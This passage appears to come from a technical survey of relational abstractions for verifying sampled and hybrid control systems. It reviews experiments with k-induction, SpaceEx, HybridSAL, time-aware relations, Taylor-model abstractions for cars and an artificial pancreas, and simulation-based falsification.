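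This gap affects sampled control in general. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, by Bahati, Ong and Ames, shows that under suitable conditions, fast enough sampling makes any violation between samples as small as desired. But in their simulation of adaptive cruise control, the original controller still left the safe set slightly at every sampling frequency, and they had to modify it to remove the violation. Schulze Darup's *Rigorous constraint satisfaction for sampled linear systems* (2016) gives an algorithm that rigorously checks a single period for one starting state and one held input. It splits the period into pieces and uses interval matrix exponentials to bound how the constrained quantity changes within each piece. A safety proof would have to cover every reachable state and input.

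In the extended version of the 2011 paper, Sankaranarayanan and Tiwari define a relation that could help. It covers a time interval [0, Δ], meaning that it contains every pair (state, later state) at most Δ seconds apart. One can compute it with a flowpipe, or by adding a clock to the doubled system and searching for a positive invariant. If R₁ covers [0, Δ₁] and R₂ covers [0, Δ₂], then composing R₁ with R₂ gives a relation that covers [0, Δ₁ + Δ₂], because any stay up to that length splits into a part covered by R₁ and a part covered by R₂. Sankaranarayanan and Tiwari build untimed relations by composing a relation with itself until no new pairs appear.

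For a sampled controller, one could presumably use the timed relation to get from each sample to the next and a relation over [0, Ts] to check the states in between. The second relation would have to include the held input and any autonomous transitions. This is an inference from the two papers, neither of which tests the combination.

### The 2012 experiments

Zutshi and colleagues first tested systems without autonomous transitions, where building the relations took well under a second. These relations are exact apart from numerical error, so counterexamples correspond to real violations at a sampling time. For an inverted pendulum whose angle had to stay between −0.05 and 0.05, bounded model checking found a violation after one step with a sampling period of Ts = 0.1. At Ts = 0.05, k-induction proved the property with k = 12 in 0.9 seconds. A controller that communicates over a network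 was also sensitive to the sampling period. At Ts = 1.7 both its variables provably stayed between −100 and 100, whereas at Ts = 1.8 they went beyond 10,000, though only after 93 steps.

The four room-heating models, in which the temperatures must not fall too low, took far more computing time. All four violated the requirement when sampled once per time unit. The first also violated it at Ts = 0.2, and its proof at Ts = 0.1 required k = 37 and took 1,967 seconds. The second model's proof at Ts = 0.2 took 160 seconds. The other two remained undecided after an hour even at their shortest sampling periods, 0.1 and 0.02. Part of the difficulty may be that a shorter period requires more steps to cover the same amount of time.

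To test autonomous transitions, Zutshi and colleagues constructed ring systems. The plant moves by itself through four stable modes into an unstable one, and the controller must detect this and return the plant to the first mode. The property to prove is that the variables stay within a given bound. The table shows the time needed to build the relation and to prove each bound; a dash means the paper reports no result.

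| Variables | Building the relation | Bound 25 | Bound 20 | Bound 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 s | – | 5.2 s | 451 s |
| 5 | 2.8 s | 34.7 s | 56.2 s | undecided after 1 hour |
| 7 | 11.9 s | 157 s | 357 s | undecided after 1 hour |
| 9 | 19.1 s | 515 s | 2,929 s | – |
| 11 | 150 s | undecided after 1 hour | – | – |

The SMT-based proof takes most of the time, and it takes much longer as the number of variables grows or the bound gets tighter.

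The navigation problems show most clearly how autonomous transitions make verification harder. In one version, the controller commands every change of cell at a sampling time. With Ts = 1, k-induction proved the forbidden cell unreachable in this version for nav01 to nav07 in under 5 seconds each, and for nav09 in 213 seconds. These results do not settle the problems that untimed relations failed on, because a vehicle that changes its dynamics only at sampling times is a different system.

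Zutshi and colleagues then increased the number of autonomous transitions, with Ts = 0.2. For nav01, the proof succeeded with 6, 14 and 21 autonomous transitions and failed without a counterexample at 24. With all transitions autonomous, the solver reported a path to the forbidden cell in each of the first four problems. Zutshi and colleagues say only that the counterexample may result from lost precision, but the 2011 proofs with untimed relations had already shown that nav01 to nav04 are safe at all times. Unless the two sets of models differ in some other respect, the reported paths are spurious. The successful proofs allow at most one autonomous transition per period, so they may miss vehicles that cut a corner, as the modified nav06 proof did.

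### The comparison with SpaceEx

Zutshi and colleagues ran the same benchmarks in SpaceEx, a flowpipe tool for hybrid systems with affine dynamics. SpaceEx reported possible violations for the inverted pendulum at Ts = 0.05, the networked controller at Ts = 1.7 and the first heating model at Ts = 0.1, all of which k-induction had proved safe. On the ring with three variables, SpaceEx took 3,475 seconds to prove the bound of 20 up to a finite time horizon, while the relational method proved it over unbounded time in about 6 seconds. With seven and nine variables, SpaceEx did not prove the bound of 25.

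SpaceEx was solving a harder problem, however, because it covers every instant, not only the samples. A violation it reports for the pendulum could therefore be real and occur between two samples, where the relational proof does not apply. SpaceEx also has many settings, and Zutshi and colleagues acknowledge that combinations they did not try might have given different results.

On the navigation problems, they judge SpaceEx as good as their method or clearly better. With all transitions autonomous, SpaceEx proved nav04 safe up to a finite horizon in 1,501 seconds, whereas the relational method produced its probably spurious counterexample. The results for commanded transitions are less favourable to SpaceEx. It proved nav07 safe over an unbounded horizon in 7 seconds, but nav04 and nav06 only up to a finite horizon, in 109 and 167 seconds, and it did not prove nav09 safe.

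The two methods can also be combined. On some of the ring systems, Zutshi and colleagues used bounds computed by SpaceEx to strengthen the property for k-induction, which then succeeded with a smaller k and in less time.

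## How later work refined and used the idea

### Automatic relations from eigenvalues

In 2011, Sankaranarayanan and Tiwari still chose template coefficients by hand. The HybridSAL relational abstracter, which Tiwari described in 2012, removes this step for linear dynamics. The user writes a hybrid system and a safety property in an extension of the input language of SAL, SRI's collection of model checkers. The tool computes a relation for each mode from the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of that mode's matrix, and outputs a discrete model that SAL can check. For real eigenvalues, it produces the eigen relations of 2011. It also finds relations for complex eigenvalues, which the eigen template did not cover.

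Complex eigenvalues come in pairs α ± iβ and describe a rotation that grows or shrinks. For each pair, the tool finds two expressions p₁ and p₂, each a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant, with

dp₁/dt = αp₁ − βp₂ and dp₂/dt = βp₁ + αp₂.

The derivative of p₁² + p₂² is then 2p₁(αp₁ − βp₂) + 2p₂(βp₁ + αp₂). The terms with β cancel, which leaves 2α(p₁² + p₂²). So p₁² + p₂² never increases if α ≤ 0 and never decreases if α ≥ 0.

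The electrical circuit discussed earlier has eigenvalues −1 ± i, and p₁ = VC − 5 and p₂ = VL satisfy the two equations. If the circuit starts at VC = 4 and VL = 0, it therefore stays within a circle of radius 1 around its resting point. This circle lies inside the square that the box relation gave.

The relation is quadratic, however, so by default the tool replaces it with a looser linear one for the SMT solver. For α ≤ 0, one valid choice is

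max(|p₁'|, |p₂'|) ≤ |p₁| + |p₂|,

because √(p₁² + p₂²) is at least the larger of |p₁| and |p₂| and at most their sum. The looser relation loses more with every use. From (1, 0) it permits a step to (1, 1), from there to (2, 2), and then to (4, 4), although the real system approaches (0, 0) when α is negative. Forbidding two flows in a row would not fully prevent this, since the same slack returns each time the system re-enters the mode.

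Computing the relations takes only simple linear algebra. Tiwari reports that the model checking that follows is orders of magnitude slower than this step, and that the tool performs as well on the navigation benchmarks as the partly manual 2011 method.

He also lists the tool's weaknesses. It computes eigenvalues and eigenvectors in floating-point arithmetic, so a relation can wrongly exclude a pair of states that the real system produces. In the earlier example, the coefficients of the sum p = 0.9239x − 0.3827y are rounded to four digits. At the state (0.41422, 1), this sum is slightly negative, while the sum with exact coefficients is slightly positive. The exact sum grows, and the rounded one eventually becomes positive too, a change that the relation excludes. Using more digits shrinks the set of such states but does not eliminate it.

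The tool also ignores mode invariants when it computes relations, so it could not find, for example, the circuit inequality VC + 5VL ≤ VC0 + 50, whose proof needs the mode invariant. It cannot handle nonlinear differential equations, and it handles sampling periods and delays in sensors and actuators poorly.

### Putting elapsed time back

An eigen relation describes how one weighted sum changes, and nothing forces two such relations to agree on how much time has passed. Mover, Cimatti and colleagues (2013), in *Time-Aware Relational Abstractions for Hybrid Systems*, illustrate the problem with the system

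dx/dt = −2x and dy/dt = 0.5 − y,

where x starts between −1 and 0.9 and y starts at 1.1 or above. The property to prove is that x always stays below y. Starting from (0.9, 1.1), the exact solution is x = 0.9e^(−2t) and y = 0.5 + 0.6e^(−t), and the gap between them never falls below its initial value of 0.2.

The untimed relation requires only that x move towards 0 and y towards 0.5. It therefore permits a step from (0.9, 1.1) to (0.9, 0.6), in which y falls while x does not change. No proof from this relation could succeed, because dx/dt = −0.2x has the same untimed relation and violates the property. With that slower decay, x is about 0.74 after one time unit and y only 0.72.

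Mover and colleagues add a clock t to the state, so that each relation also contains the elapsed time t' − t. For positive x, the exact relation is ln x − ln x' = 2(t' − t), and for y it is ln(y − 0.5) − ln(y' − 0.5) = t' − t. The two changes now have to fit the same elapsed time. But the logarithm is not linear, so they enclose it between straight lines. They cut the positive numbers at the powers of e. On each interval from eᵏ to eᵏ⁺¹, the line that joins the two ends of the curve gives a lower bound, written ln_lb, and the parallel line that touches the curve from above gives an upper bound, ln_ub. The two lines are about 0.12 apart on every interval, and because the intervals grow exponentially, a few of them cover a wide range of values. The relation for positive x becomes

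0 < x' ≤ x and ln_lb(x) − ln_ub(x') ≤ 2(t' − t) ≤ ln_ub(x) − ln_lb(x').

(The paper prints the second condition with the inequalities and the sign of the 2 reversed.)

These bounds are tight enough for the example. Suppose the system starts at (0.9, 1.1) and later reaches a state with x' ≥ y'. Since y always stays above 0.5, x' must be above 0.5 too, and by the bounds x can remain that high for at most 0.38 time units. In that time y can fall only to about 0.84, so x' must be at least 0.84. But x can remain that high for at most 0.11 time units, during which y cannot fall below 0.95. Since x never exceeds 0.9, the system cannot reach such a state.

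For complex eigenvalues, Mover and colleagues extract the elapsed time from the size and angle of the rotation. The size √(p₁² + p₂²) changes by a factor of e^(α(t' − t)). They bound it by the same maximum and sum as above, then apply the bounds on the logarithm. The signs of p₁ and p₂, and which of the two has the larger absolute value, determine which eighth of a full turn the state lies in. Comparing the old and new eighths gives the angle travelled to within an eighth of a turn in either direction, plus an unknown number of full turns. The implementation lists the cases with few full turns separately and covers the rest with one coarse condition.

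The user can adjust the precision with three settings: the number of logarithm intervals below 1, the number above 1, and the number of full turns to list. The original tool produced one fixed abstraction for each set of equations, so a user who got a spurious counterexample could not refine the abstraction.

Mover and colleagues tested the relations on controllers that push a mass on a damped spring from position 0 to position 1. A PID controller computes the force from the position error, its integral and its derivative. A PD controller omits the integral, and a PI controller omits the derivative. The position must stay between 0.9 and 1.1 after 0.5 time units. Untimed relations don't constrain when the mass arrives, so they can't usefully express this requirement, and they produced a counterexample for all three controllers.

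With time-aware relations, three logarithm intervals below 1 and the other settings at zero were enough to prove the requirement for the PID controller. The proof for the PD controller succeeded only with the finest settings tested, which were four intervals below 1, two above, and two full turns. The PI controller violates the requirement, and the solver correctly found a counterexample at every setting. Each check took less than a second. The solver searched only one step ahead, but the two proofs are complete because each system has a single mode and one step of its relation covers any length of time in that mode.

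A larger test checked whether the deflection of an active car suspension, modeled with five variables and four modes, stays within a safe interval. Untimed relations always gave a spurious counterexample, while time-aware relations gave none up to depth 4. Because the system has several modes, finding no counterexample up to that depth does not prove safety, and Mover and colleagues report no proof by k-induction. Tiwari later wrote a tool paper on time-aware relations, *Time-Aware Abstractions in HybridSal* (2015).

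### Nonlinear plants

Eigenvectors are of little help when the differential equations are nonlinear, so *Compositional Relational Abstraction for Nonlinear Hybrid Systems* (Chen, Mover and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) starts from Taylor models instead. A Taylor model is a polynomial, here in the starting state, control input and time, together with an interval that encloses the polynomial's error. The flowpipe tool Flow* computes such models for nonlinear dynamics.

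Their main example is a car with position (x, y), speed v and heading θ:

dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ,
dθ/dt = −3(θ − θ_ref) + d₁ and dv/dt = −d₂v² + u + d₃.

The controller sets the target heading θ_ref and the throttle u every 0.1 seconds. The disturbances d₁, d₂ and d₃ can vary within fixed ranges at any time, and the error interval accounts for their effect.

Chen and colleagues obtain linear arithmetic by keeping only a linear function of the state and input and enlarging the interval to cover the contribution of the nonlinear terms. The error this adds depends on the range of states. For speeds between 10 and 15, a straight line can approximate v² to within 3.125. For speeds between 0 and 50, a range ten times as wide, the best line is off by up to 312.5, a hundred times as much.

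A relation computed over a wide region can be very imprecise. One in the paper, for speeds up to 10 metres per second, leaves the car's y position after 0.1 seconds uncertain by 12 metres in either direction, although the car can travel only about one metre in that time. So the method divides the state and input space into regions. It computes a Taylor model for each region and accepts the linear relation if the error interval is narrower than a limit set by the user. Otherwise it splits the region along every dimension and tries again on each part. The final abstraction is a list of conditions of the form "if the state and input lie in this region, the next state lies within this interval around this linear function". Each condition encloses the solutions themselves, so it stays valid even if a trajectory leaves the region before the period ends, unlike in methods that replace the differential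 equations with simpler ones in each region.

Setting the time to one sampling period gives a timed relation of the kind described in the previous section. Chen and colleagues compute a relation that is polynomial in time before they set the time, because a relation that is only linear in time, as in the method of Mover and colleagues, would lose precision.

The number of regions grows very quickly with the number of dimensions, and composition reduces it. In the car model, v depends on u, and θ depends on θ_ref, but neither depends on the position. The method can therefore abstract v and θ first. The equation for x then becomes

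x(t) = x(0) + ∫ v(s) cos θ(s) ds, with s running from 0 to t,

and it only has to insert the relations for v and θ and integrate. It never has to divide the range of x or y. With an error limit of 0.5, composition reduced the number of regions from 64 to 4 and the time from 13 to 0.8 seconds. With a limit of 0.2, it produced 22 regions in 3.5 seconds. Without composition, the computation was still unfinished after 1,200 seconds and had already reached at least 8⁶, or 262,144, regions.

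The saving is largest when the variables at the end of the chain enter their own equations linearly, as x and y do. If they enter nonlinearly, the method has to handle every combination of the earlier components' regions and may have to split each one further. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this rapid growth in the number of cases is unavoidable for nonlinear systems in general.

### Results on cars and an artificial pancreas

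Chen and colleagues checked the abstractions with nuXmv, a model checker that offers bounded model checking and IC3. IC3 tries to prove a property by induction, strengthening it step by step to exclude states from which it could fail. As in 2012, the proofs cover only the sampled states. Chen and colleagues compared the results with those of Flow* itself, which computed flowpipes for the whole system under the same restriction.

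They tested 24 properties of a car that follows a road with five sections. IC3 proved nine, each in less than 0.3 seconds, and Flow* proved none. For 17 properties, Flow* failed to compute a valid enclosure because the disturbances made its flowpipes too wide to follow the car beyond the first 500 metres.

Eight of the nine proved properties concern the last two road sections, and they may hold trivially because the abstraction may never enter those sections. The paper does not discuss this possibility, but IC3 needed to explore only a single step to prove each of the eight, and it proved none of the 14 similar properties for the first three sections. The ninth property, that the speed never exceeds 25 metres per second, does not depend on the road section.

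On several properties that neither method proved, Flow* completed more steps before reporting a possible violation. For the limit on the heading in the first section, it reached step 47, whereas bounded model checking found a counterexample in the abstraction at step 8. For one limit on the car's position, the steps were 21 and 7, so the relations were evidently coarser than the flowpipes in these cases. For a platoon of three cars that must keep their distance, the paper calls its method slightly better than Flow*, but its results show counterexamples after one or two steps with relations and after three with Flow*.

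The artificial pancreas is a device that delivers insulin automatically to people with type 1 diabetes. Its model has ten variables for insulin and glucose in the body, seven in a linear component and three in a nonlinear one. An uncontrolled input represents glucose from a meal. With an error limit of 1, composition gave an abstraction with four regions in 4.9 seconds, while the computation without composition again exceeded 1,200 seconds.

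Chen and colleagues tested three insulin controllers, one of them based on an algorithm that had undergone advanced clinical trials. They wanted to show that blood glucose never falls below 70 mg/dl, the clinical threshold for hypoglycaemia. Neither bounded model checking with the four-region abstraction nor Flow* proved this for any controller. Bounded model checking did rule out violations for the first 20 control steps. Flow* reported a possible violation at step 7 for all three controllers, after 13 to 17 seconds. This violation was spurious, because the abstraction contains all the real behaviour at the sampling times and bounded model checking had found no violation that early. Flow* still did not get past step 7 with a much smaller time step and a polynomial of higher degree, even after more than 1,800 seconds. A second property, that glucose never exceeds 300 mg/dl, appears in the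 paper without results.

### The solver as the bottleneck

Building the abstraction usually took seconds in these experiments, but the model checker often reached its 600-second limit, partly because of the number of regions. The SMT solver has to decide which region the state is in at every step, so 22 regions and ten steps allow up to 22¹⁰, or about 27 trillion, sequences of regions. The solver can rule out most of them without examining each one, but bounded model checking still covered fewer steps when there were more regions. For a platoon of seven cars, it covered three steps with 4 regions per car and only two with 22. For the artificial pancreas, it covered 20 steps with 4 regions and only one with 28.

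But using fewer regions does not always help. With a single-region abstraction of the pancreas and a looser error limit, the analysis reached only two steps for two of the controllers. Chen and colleagues also blame the solver's arithmetic. The coefficients come from floating-point computations and have many digits, so SMT solvers take a long time to calculate with them exactly. Chen and colleagues suggest that solvers use floating-point arithmetic instead, and that the tool split a region only when the proof turns out to need it.

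### Relations explored by simulation

All these methods need the plant's differential equations, but engineers often have only a simulation model too complicated to analyse symbolically. In *Multiple Shooting, CEGAR-based Falsification for Hybrid Systems*, Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2014) treat such a model as a black box and use it to look for violations.

They divide the state space into small cells and relate one cell to another if some state in the first can reach some state in the second in exactly one fixed time step. This is close to a timed relation, with cells in place of individual states. The complete relation would contain every real step, so it could support a safety proof at the sampled times. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, and deciding whether two cells are related requires reasoning about nonlinear dynamics that is often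 infeasible.

Zutshi and colleagues therefore run short simulations from random states and record which cells they connect. A path through the recorded connections is a chain of simulated pieces with gaps between them, because a piece can start at a different point in a cell from where the previous one ended. The method looks for a path with small gaps from an initial cell to an unsafe one, divides the cells along it into smaller ones, and simulates again. At each stage it also runs complete simulations to check whether the path corresponds to a real violation.

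A relation learned in this way no longer guarantees safety, because the simulations may have missed a connection between two cells. Zutshi and colleagues call their approach "unsuitable for proving properties". But the violations it finds are complete simulated runs, so they are real apart from numerical error, and using a simulator with guaranteed error bounds removes that doubt. The search can still miss violations that disappear when the starting state changes slightly.

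Their introductory example is an oscillator with the equations dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = −5(x₁² − 1)x₂ − x₁. Of 1,000 random simulations from its initial region, one reached the unsafe region. Chains of short pieces make such rare runs easier to find, because a piece can start anywhere in the state space, including close to the unsafe region. In *Symbolic-Numeric Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Software*, Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2016) also simulate the plant and group its states. But they analyse the controller's code symbolically, so one analysis can cover many inputs to the software.
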